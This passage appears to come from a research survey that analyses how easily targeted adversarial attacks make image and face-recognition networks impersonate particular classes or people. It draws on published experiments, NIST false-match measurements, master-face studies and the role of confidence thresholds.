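One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared aiming at the average output for a target class's easy examples with aiming at randomly chosen examples of the same class. Across three attack methods and six pairs of networks, aiming at the easy examples worked better in all 18 comparisons, by 1 to 3 percentage points, with success rates of about 11% to 20%. The gain over an ordinary attack that only raises the target's probability was always below 1 point.

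An ImageNet experiment only weakly supports density as the reason. Gao and colleagues built a more elaborate attack around easy examples and measured the density of target-class images around 450 photographs before and after the attack. With a budget of 16/255, the number of photographs in the upper half of the density scale rose from 268 to 283. The attack usually transferred better than its closest competitor, but most photographs can't have moved far towards denser regions by this measure.

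These experiments compare places to aim within a class, so they don't test whether a uniform class, with tightly packed examples, is an easier target for transfer attacks than a varied class, with scattered ones. Medi and colleagues' suggestion, by contrast, implies that varied classes are easier targets. Both could be true, because transfer depends on whether two networks agree, while their suggestion is about how close the boundary is on one network. The CLIP-based attack's CIFAR-10 results can't show whether uniform or varied classes are easier, because success averaged at least 90% for all five targets compared.

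### What evening out the classes does to targets

Adversarial training leaves some classes much less robust than others. Several researchers have tried to correct this, usually by making a network about equally accurate on every class, which evens out the rows of the success matrix. *Fair-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) uses targeted attacks during training to make a network fairer in this sense.

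Making classes equally robust can change which targets are easy. In the example with two classes on a line, moving the boundary from 4.5 back to 5 does this. The share of class A's images that an attack can push into B falls from 37.5% to 25%, but the share of B's images that it can push into A doubles from 12.5% to 25%. If deer's weakness comes from a badly placed boundary, protecting deer photographs could make it easier to push other photographs into the deer class.

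A method that gives weak classes more weight in training seems to have this kind of trade-off. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, one version of it lowered the worst class's error under attack from 81.2% to 76.2% but raised average error on unaltered images from 13.4% to 15.1%. They report that classes that had done well got worse.

Sun and colleagues tried to even out the columns too. Their training method attacks each image step by step and stops once the network misclassifies it, so classes that are easy to attack receive smaller perturbations. It then penalises the network if its probabilities are spread unevenly over the classes for either the last version the network classified correctly or the first it misclassified. The aim is for no wrong class to be more likely than the others when an image is near a boundary.

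The worst class's error under attack fell to 70.3%, and the average error fell from 52.9% to 44.5%. Without the penalty for uneven probabilities, these errors were 73.9% and 47.9%, so the penalty contributed to both improvements.

All these figures count errors by the class an image came from, so they don't show whether fewer images were misclassified as cat after the new training, or whether targeted attacks on different classes became equally successful. The penalty could even out the targets by making cat harder to reach or by bringing the more distant classes closer. In the second case, an attacker targeting one of those distant classes would succeed more easily on the fairer network, even if fewer untargeted attacks succeeded.

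## Which faces can be impersonated, and by whom

An identity classifier can have thousands of classes, and all of them are faces. To tell people apart, the network has to use much finer details than it would need to tell a truck from a frog. The classes also form clusters, because a face network tends to represent people of the same skin colour, sex or age more similarly. The number of people in each cluster depends on whose photographs the developers collected.

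Similarity should therefore matter more for faces than it did for everyday objects, since almost everyone on a long list of identities has lookalikes. Rival classes should also matter more, because a change that moves Michael Crichton's photograph towards Boris Kodjoe may first cause the classifier to identify it as somebody who resembles Kodjoe.

### Three attackers and 2,622 names

The most detailed measurements of impersonation on an identity classifier come from Li and colleagues. They attacked VGG-Face, a 2015 classifier of 2,622 celebrities, whose dataset has about 1,000 photographs of each person. Their white-box attack changed the image in small steps towards the target and stopped as soon as the network output the target's name. They called the size of the change the noise level and found that people could easily see changes above level 2.

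At that level, the attack could pass off the actor Abbie Cornish as 58% of the other people on the list. It could pass off the actor Aaron Yoo as 17.7% of them and the composer A.R. Rahman as 6.5%. Li and colleagues describe Cornish as white, Yoo as Asian and Rahman as Indian, and suggest that the attack worked better for Cornish because most people in the dataset are white.

Differences in group size alone could produce a gap like this. Suppose everyone can pass as 60% of the people in their own group and 10% of everyone else. Someone whose group makes up 80% of the list could then pass as 50% of the people on it, while someone whose group makes up 5% could pass as only 12.5%, even though both are equally good at impersonation.

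Li and colleagues estimated the average success rate by drawing 100 people at random, attacking every pair, and repeating this ten times. The attack succeeded 10.4% of the time at noise level 1.5 and 39.9% at level 2. Because raising the noise level by a third nearly quadrupled the success rate, comparisons between groups on this network could look very different at another level.

### Attacks within and between groups

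Li and colleagues next used young white men as attackers and varied the targets. The attack succeeded 25.65% of the time against other young white men at level 1.5. At level 2, it succeeded about 40% of the time against young white women and against older white men, but only 31.85% of the time against young Black men. They conclude that attackers can most easily impersonate people of their own sex, age and skin colour, and that skin colour matters most.

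Their figures for individual pairs are less tidy. They measured the noise level that four pale-skinned men needed to pass as each of ten targets. Target 1 was a woman, and Li and colleagues suggest that targets 6 to 10 were harder because they differed from the attackers in skin colour, age or both. These are the averages for each attacker:

| Attacker | Target 1 | Targets 2–5 | Targets 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
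| a | 2.55 | 1.67 | 2.61 |
| b | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.29 |
| c | 2.14 | 1.47 | 3.04 |
| d | 2.75 | 1.82 | 1.86 |

The expected gap between the last two columns is large for attackers a and c, small for b and almost absent for d. One target with an extreme value of 5.96 raises the average for c, but the average would still be 2.32 without that target.

With the adjustments used earlier for source and target classes, the target accounts for about 35% of the variation in these 40 noise levels and the attacker for 3%. The other 62% comes from the particular pairing, the photographs and chance. Comparing ratios instead of differences, which reduces the influence of the extreme value, gives almost the same split. In Jere and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, source and target together explained about 62% of the variation, compared with about 38% here. The particular pairing of attacker and target seems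 to matter more for faces, although four similar attackers are a small sample.

The group experiments can't show whether resemblance is the cause, because all the attackers were young white men. The low success rate against Black men could mean that attacks work less well when the attacker and target differ in skin colour. It could also mean that Black men are hard for anyone to impersonate on this network, including other Black men. Attacks by Black men on other Black men would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues did not run any.

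The comparison between 25.65% within one group and 10.4% for random pairs has a similar problem, because the random pairs had different attackers as well as different targets. If young white men are good attackers on VGG-Face no matter whom they target, part of their advantage does not come from resembling the target.

Some evidence suggests that attackers differ in how well they can impersonate others. If only the similarity between faces mattered, attacks between two groups would succeed about equally often in both directions. Young white men impersonated Black men in 31.85% of attempts, but Rahman impersonated only 6.5% of the targets on a mostly white list, and Yoo 17.7%. VGG-Face might separate Indian and East Asian faces from white ones much more sharply than it separates Black faces from white ones. If not, something about these two attackers made them weak, possibly just the photographs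 used.

Li and colleagues also infer, from the group results and earlier research, that VGG-Face relies more on colour than on shape and texture. They did not test this by changing the colours. Skin colour was also confounded with the number of training examples. They could find only 69 young Black men to label, compared with 100 people for each of the other groups, and did not control for the number of people like the target in the training data.

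Other experiments give mixed support for choosing a similar target. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) reports 20 attempts against each of several small lists of enrolled people, using faces altered with makeup or facial hair. Attempts succeeded more often when the attacker shared a gender and ethnicity with someone on the list. Passing as anyone on the list counted as a success, so this shows only that it helps to have a similar person on the list.

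In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) found no such advantage from similarity. Ten volunteers each tried to impersonate the five people in a large public collection whose faces a network scored as most similar to their own. They succeeded 88% of the time on one network and 78% on another. Twenty-five volunteers who all tried to impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson did slightly better, at 92% and 84%. With rates this high and so few volunteers, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from similarity.

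### One change for several photographs

The success rates so far are mostly for changes made for a single photograph. An impersonator whose pose and lighting vary would need a universal perturbation, a single change that works across photographs. When Li and colleagues required the same change to work on two photographs of the attacker, success at level 2 fell from 39.9% to 2.28%, and with three photographs it fell to 0.6%. In one example with Crichton, the noise level needed rose from 1.75 for one photograph to 3.60 for two and 7.89 for three.

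The results differ when the attack can make much larger changes to the image. In *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) computed a single change for all photographs of one person, using a newer face network with the ResNet-50 design. They tried five randomly chosen pairs of people and tested each change on 50 photographs not used to compute it. When pixel values could change by up to 15 out of 255, the network identified between 74% and 88% of the photographs as the target. With an L2 limit of 4,500, the range was 76% to 84%.

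On Li and colleagues' scale, that L2 limit is a noise level of about 11.6, assuming the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels. This is nearly six times the level at which their attack almost always failed. Li and colleagues also counted an attempt as successful only if the change worked on every photograph. If a change has an independent 80% chance of working on each photograph, it will work on all three photographs in a set only 51% of the time. The two results are therefore compatible, and a shared change exists for at least some pairs of people if it is allowed to be large enough.

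Akhtar and colleagues tested only five pairs of people, too few to show who is easier to impersonate. With 50 photographs per pair, chance alone could account for most of the differences between pairs. They also found that the change used to make one person pass for another rarely worked on photographs of other people, producing the target's name less than 2% of the time on average. The equivalent figure for ImageNet classifiers was between 24% and 56%.

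Li and colleagues' impersonations did not transfer to another network. They tried 10,000 altered photographs on AlexNet, an earlier design that they had retrained on the same celebrities. AlexNet misidentified most of the photographs but did not give the intended name to any of them.

The stopping rule probably contributed to this, because it left the target with only a narrow lead on VGG-Face. The photographs did have some robustness, as all 100 that the researchers passed through three standard noise filters still fooled VGG-Face. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the original photographs AlexNet recognised, so the attack may not have caused all of its errors. This attack transferred badly between two old networks, but impersonation might still transfer in other cases.

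### When no change is needed

Nobody seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' group comparison on a modern face network, but there are extensive official measurements of how often such networks mistake one unaltered face for another. In verification, the false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts as the same person. It is also the success rate of impersonation with a perturbation budget of zero, because these pairs match without any perturbation.

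The largest measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. The rates of failing to match two photographs of the same person usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On good-quality photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans.

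More recent algorithms make far fewer errors, but large differences remain. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, presented the results of one algorithm for men aged 20 to 35, using a single acceptance threshold for everyone. These are the rates when both men were born in the same country:

| Country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
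| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

Two men from Ghana were about 15 times as likely to match falsely as two men from Poland. When one man came from Ghana and the other from Poland, the false match rate was about one in a million, and many other pairs from different regions had similarly low rates. This is much stronger evidence than Li and colleagues' that face networks place people of similar origin close together, because it covers every combination of 22 countries instead of one row of comparisons.

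Family members can look even more alike. Grother notes that Apple puts the chance of a false match with Face ID at about one in a million, but warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike, and children under 13.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives two reasons why false match rates vary. Some people's faces are physically more alike, and some groups may be under-represented in the training photographs. The 2019 results suggest that physical likeness can't be the whole explanation, because several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for the same East Asian faces that other algorithms confused. The developers' training data is an obvious candidate for the difference, but NIST tests algorithms without seeing that data.

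Sex is a more consistent factor. Grother and colleagues found more false matches among women than among men across algorithms and datasets, though the difference was smaller than the one between races. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports the same pattern on ArcFace, a widely used method for training face networks. Among Caucasian, African American and Asian people, photographs of different women scored as more similar than photographs of different men. Photographs of the same woman also scored as less similar than photographs of the same man, so the scores for same-person and different-person pairs were closer together for women.

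These results suggest that the combinations Li and colleagues left out may be among the easiest. On a modern network, a Ghanaian man might need a smaller change to pass as another Ghanaian man than a Polish man would need to pass as another Polish man. This is only a prediction, because a false match rate of 1 in 1,550 describes the few most similar pairs, while an attack's success rate at a useful budget also depends on ordinary pairs. Which group is easier to attack could also change as the budget grows, as it can for any two targets.

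### Who is on the list

Searching for a face in a list of many people adds another source of unevenness, because a group with more people on the list offers more chances of a false match. In one example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, searches for East Asian women who were not on the list returned a false match about 200 times as often as searches for European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the European rate.

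But the list contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches are with women from the same region, dividing by these numbers gives a rough rate per person on the list. East Asian women then have about 60 times the European rate and West African women about 50 times, so most of the apparent difference between those two groups came from the make-up of the list. Another algorithm kept every group of women within three times the European rate on the same list, so neither high rate is inevitable.

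The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) avoided this problem by using a balanced list to test the algorithm that British police used to search custody photographs. The list held about 180,000 images, with roughly 30,000 of each sex in each of three ethnic groups. At one acceptance threshold, searches for people who were not on the list returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At a stricter threshold there were no false matches. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the government has since bought a replacement that can run at settings with no significant variation between groups.

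The 9.9% rate for Black women comes from only 60 people. The laboratory searched with an average of nearly ten photographs per person, so that rate is about 58 false matches. Six women could account for all of them if every photograph of each woman falsely matched someone. The published rates don't show whether the matches were concentrated like this or spread across the group, so the group's average could be far from the rate for most of its members.

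### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Some people cause more than their share of errors in biometric systems. Researchers describe these differences between people with animal names, which come from work on recognising speakers by their voices that Doddington and colleagues published in 1998. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) defines sheep as easy to recognise, goats as hard to recognise, lambs as easy to imitate, and wolves as able to imitate others easily.

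In a success matrix, lambs are the targets with high column averages and wolves are the sources with high row averages. Abbie Cornish appears to be a wolf on VGG-Face, at least with the photograph that Li and colleagues used.

Lambs, who are easy to imitate, and wolves, who are good at imitating others, are harder to tell apart in a system that compares embeddings. The similarity between two embeddings is usually the same in either direction, so if Ana's photograph matches Ben's, then Ben's matches Ana's. Someone whose embedding is close to many other people's is therefore both a lamb and a wolf. The two roles differ again once an attacker can alter the photograph, because one person's photograph may be easier to change than another's.

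These labels depend on the recognition system as well as the person. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) reports 12 tests of iris recognition on one set of eye images, varying the size of the code that represented each iris, the method of computing it and the rules for accepting a match. The people classed as wolves, lambs or goats changed with these settings. The same person could presumably be a lamb on one face network and a sheep on another, much as "road" was a hard target for convolutional networks and an easy one for transformers.

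### Why a distinctive face may be no harder to impersonate

A distinctive face might seem safer from attack. Garofalo, Van hamme and colleagues (2022), in *One of a Kind*, tested this idea for dodging. They measured a person's uniqueness as

U = average of log(D_other / D_own)

where the average is over the person's photographs, D_own is a photograph's average distance in the embedding space from the person's own photographs, and D_other is its average distance from photographs of other people. A person scores highly if their own photographs lie close together, if other people's lie far away, or both. The logarithm allows the score to be split exactly into these two parts.

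They then searched for the smallest budget at which a white-box attack could move a photograph's embedding far enough that the system no longer accepted the altered and original photographs as the same person. They tested six face networks with two attacks and two norms.

In all 24 combinations, people who were more unique tended to need larger changes (Kendall's rank correlation τ was between 0.34 and 0.49). If there are no ties, this means that in 67% to about 75% of pairs, the more unique person also needed the larger change.

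Almost all of this came from how tightly a person's own photographs clustered. That part of the score alone had correlations of 0.34 to 0.49, while distance from other people had correlations between −0.26 and 0.07, most of which were not statistically significant. The word "uniqueness" is therefore misleading here, because people were hard to hide when the network represented their photographs consistently, whether or not those representations were far from other people's.

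Garofalo and colleagues conclude that goats are especially vulnerable to dodging attacks. Poor matches between a goat's photographs don't directly explain this, because the attack compared the altered photograph only with its own original. Some people's embeddings may be more sensitive than others'. If a new pose or different lighting moves someone's embedding a long way, a small change to the pixels might do so too.

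These results may not hold for impersonation, which Garofalo and colleagues leave to future work. A dodger can move the embedding in any direction, but an impersonator has to move it towards one person. Suppose a system accepts two photographs whose embeddings are less than 70° apart, and strangers are typically 90° apart. A dodger has to move the embedding 70°, while a typical impersonator has to move it only 20°, and one who starts 80° from the target only 10°. Distance from other people hardly mattered for dodging, but in this example it determines how far an impersonator has to move the embedding.

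If sensitivity explains the dodging results, goats (people the system often fails to recognise) might be unusually good wolves (people who can pass as others), because their embeddings would move easily towards those of other people as well as away from their own enrolled embeddings. That would not make them lambs (people who are easy to impersonate), because whether someone else can pass as a goat depends on that other person's photograph and on where the goat's enrolled photograph lies in the embedding space.

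Another possibility is that an identity classifier's easy targets are people whose training photographs vary widely, as Medi and colleagues suggested for cats. These people would then be easy both to hide and to impersonate. No published measurement shows which of these patterns holds for faces.

### Faces that match many people

A master face is an image made to match as many different people as possible. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) calls them synthetic wolves. Early versions drew a lot of attention, but several later studies found that they did no better on modern networks than ordinary photographs of strangers.

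Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, show that this conclusion was too strong. They treat impersonation as a coverage problem, where the aim is to choose a fixed number of faces that match as many people as possible. Each face matches everyone whose embedding lies within a certain distance of its own. If embeddings were spread evenly, choosing faces carefully would match very few more people than choosing them at random, so a large gain over random faces shows that people's embeddings are clustered.

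The table shows the share of people matched by at least one of 30 faces, on one open model and on a commercial Amazon service. Where there are two figures, each comes from a different collection of test photographs.

| False match rate | Open model, random faces | Open model, master faces | Amazon, random faces | Amazon, master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0–3.1% | 12.1–12.5% | 2.9–3.3% | 5.2–7.4% |
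| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% | 1.7–2.2% | 0.29–0.33% | 0.8–1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05–0.06% | 0.2–0.3% | 0.04–0.05% | 0.11–0.15% |

The random faces did about as well as expected, since thirty faces that each match one person in 1,000 should together match about 3% of people. On the open model, the master faces matched four to seven times as many people as the random faces did. With only five faces, the ratio was sometimes higher, up to 9.5, because the first few could cover the most crowded regions. At the strictest setting, these ratios depend on small numbers. The highest coverage there, 0.285%, is about 30 of the 10,572 people in one collection, compared with six or seven for random faces.

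Master faces therefore do work against modern networks, but even at the loosest setting, 30 of them matched only a little over 12% of people. Those people are lambs in the sense that their faces lie in crowded parts of the embedding space.

Coverage is also of little use for judging whether an attacker can impersonate a chosen person, since the attacker does not decide who gets matched. It matters more when matching anyone is enough. If each person independently has a chance ρ of matching at least one of the faces, the chance of matching somebody on a list of N people is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ. For a list of 100 people and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance, based on the open model's figures, is 82% to 89% for the 30 master faces and about 28% for random ones.

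The master faces for Amazon's service look like white men, yet the people they matched included women and people who were not white. NIST found that false matches between people from different regions are rare, but it compared photographs of real people. Paik and Hwang first chose points in the embedding space and then generated pictures to fit them. They attribute the pictures' appearance to the collection of faces their method drew on, which probably contained mostly white men. A picture made this way can lie close in that space to people it does not resemble to a human eye, so visible likeness is a poorer guide to who can be impersonated when the attacker's face is artificial.

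## Being labelled as the target and being accepted with confidence

Most of the success rates so far count an attack as successful if the target ranks first, even by a small margin. Face recognition systems often also require a minimum score. An identity classifier can reject any answer whose probability is below an acceptance threshold, and a verification system always requires a minimum similarity. A system may therefore label an image as the target and still reject it. For some targets, most failed attacks fail because of this second requirement, so the ranking of targets from easiest to hardest can change when it is applied.

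### First place with a low probability

Suppose an attack has raised the target's logit to 5 and lowered the source's to 3, and every other person on the classifier's list has a logit of 2.5. The target ranks first, with a logit 2 above the source's, however long the list is, but its softmax probability falls as the list grows. The probability is 56% with eight people besides the source and target, 11% with 100, and 0.5% with 2,620, as on VGG-Face's list of celebrities.

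A 90% confidence threshold would reject all three. To pass it with the other logits unchanged, the target's logit would have to rise to 7.0 when there are eight other classes and to 9.3 when there are 100.

Real lists are less crowded than this, because most people on them look nothing like the altered photograph. A thousand people with logits of −5 together receive only about half as much probability as one person with a logit of 2.5. The crowding therefore depends on how many people on the list resemble the target.

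Even one person on the classifier's list who looks like the target can keep the attacker from being accepted with confidence. If a lookalike's logit stays 1 below the target's while the attack raises both, the target's probability can't exceed about 73%. With three such lookalikes, the limit is about 48%. In both cases the classifier labels the attacker as the target, but the probability stays below a 90% threshold. The attack is still likely to start closer to a target who resembles the attacker, but if that target also resembles many other people on the list, their logits may rise too and limit the target's probability.

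Li and colleagues' attack stopped as soon as VGG-Face labelled the photograph as the target. At the boundary where two classes tie for first place, neither can have a probability above 50%. Unless the last step went well past that boundary, a 90% threshold would have rejected nearly all of those impersonations. The attack could have continued, but only by changing the photographs more.

### What a 90% probability means

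A probability threshold is also hard to compare between networks. Many face networks compute each logit as s × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the face's embedding and a vector that stands for the identity, and s is a fixed scale. The highest possible logit is therefore s. *AdaCos* (2019) reports that the angles to other identities stay around 90°, where the cosine is 0. With C identities on the list, the highest probability that any photograph can reach is then about

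exp(s) / (exp(s) + C − 1)

This gives a confidence of 94% for ten identities and a scale of 5. With a scale of 10, the confidence is 92% for 2,000 identities and 52% for 20,000, even for a perfect photograph of the right person.

The assumption of 90° also depends on the number of identities. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (2018) notes that identities can all be at least 90° apart if there are fewer than twice as many identities as embedding dimensions. A 512-dimensional embedding has room for about 1,000 such identities, and with more than that, some have to be closer together.

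Developers can choose the scale to suit the list. *CosFace* (2018) derives the smallest scale at which a face pointing exactly along its identity's vector can be expected to reach a probability P:

s ≥ ((C − 1) / C) × ln((C − 1)P / (1 − P))

For a probability of 90%, the scale has to be at least 4.0 with 10 identities, 7.1 with 143 and 10.1 with 2,622.

A very large scale causes the opposite problem. According to *AdaCos*, it produces high probabilities even for faces nearly at right angles to the identity's vector. Suppose a face is 80° from the target's vector and 90° from those of the other 2,621 people on a list. The target's probability is 0.2% with a scale of 10 and 96% with a scale of 64. The angles and the ranking are the same in both cases, but a 90% threshold would stop this impersonation only on the network with a scale of 10.

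### Six people to impersonate

An early physical experiment shows how much a threshold can change the results. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) had three members of their team wear glasses with printed patterns and try to pass as randomly chosen people. They attacked two identity classifiers built on VGG-Face's features, one covering 10 people and the other 143. Attacker A was a white man, B a South Asian woman and C a Middle Eastern man.

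They set the acceptance threshold at 0.85 for the shorter list and 0.90 for the longer one.

| People on list | Attacker | Target | Named as target | Above threshold | Target's mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% | 0.78 |
| 10 | B | Attacker C | 88.00% | 75.00% | 0.75 |
| 10 | C | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 143 | A | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
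| 143 | B | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 143 | C | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |

(For Daly, the paper gives 0.90 in one place and 0.99 in another. The higher figure is more plausible, since every image passed the threshold of 0.90.)

It was equally easy to be labelled as Jovovich or as C, but the two targets differed a good deal once the threshold applied. Powell, too, could come first with a low probability. His mean probability was 0.08 over all the images and he came first in 16% of them, so his probability in those images averaged at most about 0.5, and less if he had any probability in the rest.

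On the longer list, with a threshold of 0.90, the network accepted 92% of genuine photographs and 0.4% of wrong answers. Rejecting all the wrong answers would have required a threshold so high that the network would have accepted only 41% of genuine photographs.

Sharif and colleagues suspected that some targets are especially hard for some attackers to impersonate, though they also thought a better attack would raise the low success rates. Six pairs are too few to show much about which targets those are. C also had an unusual disadvantage on the shorter list because he was the only person who wore glasses in that network's training photographs. They conjecture that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, which made it hard for him to avoid being recognised as himself.

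### Twelve more, after some failures

Three years later, the same team tested a new attack on four classifiers in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019). Two classifiers again used VGG-Face's features, and two used those of OpenFace, a much smaller network. The same three people wore the glasses, and this time the researchers measured the share of video frames in which the classifier labelled the wearer as the target.

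| Network and list | Threshold | Attacker | Target | Targets tried | Named as target | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, 10 | 0.92 | A | Milla Jovovich | 2 | 88% | 0% |
| VGG-Face, 10 | 0.92 | B | Brad Pitt | 1 | 100% | 96% |
| VGG-Face, 10 | 0.92 | C | A colleague | 1 | 100% | 74% |
| VGG-Face, 143 | 0.82 | A | Ashton Kutcher | 2 | 28% | 0% |
| VGG-Face, 143 | 0.82 | B | Daniel Radcliffe | 2 | 3% | 0% |
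| VGG-Face, 143 | 0.82 | C | Alicia Keys | 2 | 89% | 41% |
| OpenFace, 10 | 0.55 | A | Brad Pitt | 2 | 65% | 55% |
| OpenFace, 10 | 0.55 | B | The same colleague | 1 | 98% | 95% |
| OpenFace, 10 | 0.55 | C | Brad Pitt | 2 | 28% | 23% |
| OpenFace, 143 | 0.91 | A | Aaron Eckhart | 4 | 99% | 25% |
| OpenFace, 143 | 0.91 | B | Eva Mendes | 2 | 53% | 39% |
| OpenFace, 143 | 0.91 | C | Carson Daly | 1 | 60% | 0% |

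On average, the networks labelled the face as the target in 68% of frames, but the target's probability passed the threshold in only 37%. The gap was largest for Jovovich, at 88% and 0%. On the OpenFace network with 143 people, Eckhart had by far the higher success rate when only the label counted, but Mendes had the higher rate when the probability had to exceed 0.91.

The length of the list may have contributed. On the VGG-Face networks, 34% of the frames labelled as the target passed the threshold when the list had 143 people, compared with 59% when it had ten, even though the longer list had the lower threshold. This drop would be expected if the probability were split among more people, but each figure comes from three pairs.

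These results also make the typical target look easier to impersonate than it was. When an impersonation failed, the researchers drew another target at random. They tried 22 targets to fill the 12 rows, and Eckhart was the fourth one that A tried. If the ten abandoned attempts had success rates near zero, the average rate of being labelled as the target falls from 68% to about 37%, and the average rate of being accepted above the threshold falls from 37% to about 20%.

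According to Sharif and colleagues, the attempts on the abandoned targets failed mainly because the patterns needed colours that could not be printed, so the classifier wasn't necessarily hard to fool into choosing those targets. Their statistical analysis of all the physical images supports this. The odds of fooling a network with patterns at the least printable end of their scale were about a third of the odds at the most printable end.

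A target's difficulty in these experiments also depended on the attack method and the test conditions, which have little to do with the target. C passed as the colleague in every frame with the new attack, but with the 2016 attack he was never recognised as the colleague or any of his other three targets. In a second round, the attackers kept their heads still while the lighting changed. B's success on OpenFace fell from 98% to 38% as the colleague and from 53% to 9% as Mendes, while A's success as Pitt rose from 65% to 100%. The experiments are good evidence that a classifier can label an attacker as the target without enough confidence to accept him, but they are almost useless for ranking people by how easy they are to impersonate.

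### Other people in between

Digital attacks, which alter only the glasses in a photograph, avoid the problems of printing and lighting. In 2016, digital impersonation succeeded every time against classifiers that could identify 10 or 143 people, and 91.67% of the time against one that could identify 2,622. Sharif and colleagues hypothesized that in a classifier with many identities, some may lie between the attacker and the target, so the attack has to cross several class boundaries instead of one.

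The evidence for this is thin. The researchers tested 20 attackers on the longest list with three photographs each, so 91.67% means five failures in 60 attempts. Two difficult attacker-target pairs could account for all five. The classifiers also differed in both list length and training data, with about 1,000 training photographs per person for VGG-Face and about 40 for the two classifiers with shorter lists.

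They also found that an attack allowed to change the whole face succeeded every time against the classifier with 2,622 identities. Any identities in between therefore didn't make a target unreachable, but they may have made it harder to reach when the attack could change only the glasses, because such an attack has fewer ways to avoid a rival class.

The 2019 study used a stricter test, in which the target's probability had to exceed 0.92. It compared four digital attacks on the glasses:

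| Attack | VGG-Face, 10 | VGG-Face, 143 | OpenFace, 10 | OpenFace, 143 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 100% | 88% | 100% | 90% |
| 2016 attack, no limit on colour changes | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| 2016 attack, changes up to 47% of the range | 100% | 82% | 87% | 78% |
| Similar attack, changes up to 12% of the range | 10% | 3% | 13% | 11% |

Every attack did worse on the longer list with both kinds of network. Some of the differences are within the margin of error, and the comparisons are not independent, because all the attacks used the same set-up.

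The longer list had the opposite effect on dodging. With the tightest limit on colour changes, dodging succeeded 37% of the time on VGG-Face with ten people and 53% with 143. On OpenFace, it rose from 43% to 85%. A longer list puts more wrong answers close by, and dodging succeeds with any of them.

These figures can't confirm the hypothesis about identities in between, because dividing the probability among more people would produce the same pattern. Adding people makes it harder for a target's probability to exceed 0.92 and easier for a dodger's own probability to fall below 0.01, which the study required for successful dodging. The OpenFace network with 143 people recognised only 86% of unaltered photographs.

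An experiment could separate the two explanations. After a failed attack on VGG-Face, the researcher would note which third person the network had named, ignore that person's logit, and run the attack again. If the target now came first, that person's logit had kept it from doing so before. If the target had already come first but with too low a probability, the researcher could check which other people had the remaining probability.

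### From a name to a match

A verification system checks whether two photographs show the same person, so an attack that changes a classifier's answer may not fool it. Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on a face network with an added 500-person classifier. They altered photographs until the classifier gave the wrong name, then checked whether each altered photograph's embedding matched that of a real photograph of the person named. The threshold for accepting a match was a cosine similarity of 0.448.

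Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack raised the share of photographs that matched from 8.0% to 9.3%. Another attack, which moved the embedding towards the target's, raised it from about 4% to about 93%. Photographs that had fooled the classifier were generally farther from the average embedding of the person named than photographs altered by the embedding attack were.

Their targeted result for Carlini and Wagner's attack is harder to interpret. Matches fell from 50.5% to 34.9%, but the pairs showed different people, so far fewer than half should have matched before the attack. The choice of pairs or the calculation must have differed from the other tests, so the untargeted result is safer to rely on.

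Verification also removes competition from other identities, because the system compares only two photographs and no third person can outscore the target or take a share of the probability. An attacker could therefore find it hard to be accepted as someone with many lookalikes by an identity classifier but easy in verification, where a crowded part of the embedding space makes false matches more likely.

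### How far the embedding has to turn

Most modern face networks give every embedding the same length, so only the angle between two embeddings matters. A higher cosine means a smaller angle. *ArcFace* (2018) trains on these angles directly by placing a margin between faces and the centres of other identities.

An attacker has to turn the embedding towards the target's. Suppose one target's embedding is 75° from the attacker's and another's is 90° away. In a classifier with only the attacker and the target on its list, the boundary is halfway between them. In verification, a cosine threshold of 0.4 accepts any angle up to 66.4°, and a threshold of 0.7 accepts any angle up to 45.6°. These are the turns needed:

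| System | Target 75° away | Target 90° away | Saving for the nearer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person classifier | 37.5° | 45° | 17% |
| Verification, threshold 0.4 | 8.6° | 23.6° | 64% |
| Verification, threshold 0.7 | 29.4° | 44.4° | 34% |

A stricter threshold makes both targets harder to reach and reduces the relative advantage of the more similar one. If the threshold approached 1, this advantage would fall to 17%, the same as in the classifier.

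The difference in degrees, however, stays at 15° for any threshold that rejects both targets before the attack. An attacker who can turn the embedding by 20° reaches only the nearer target at a threshold of 0.4 and neither at 0.7. One who can turn it by 35° reaches both at 0.4 and only the nearer at 0.7. Tightening the threshold can therefore make success more or less even across targets, depending on the attack's strength.

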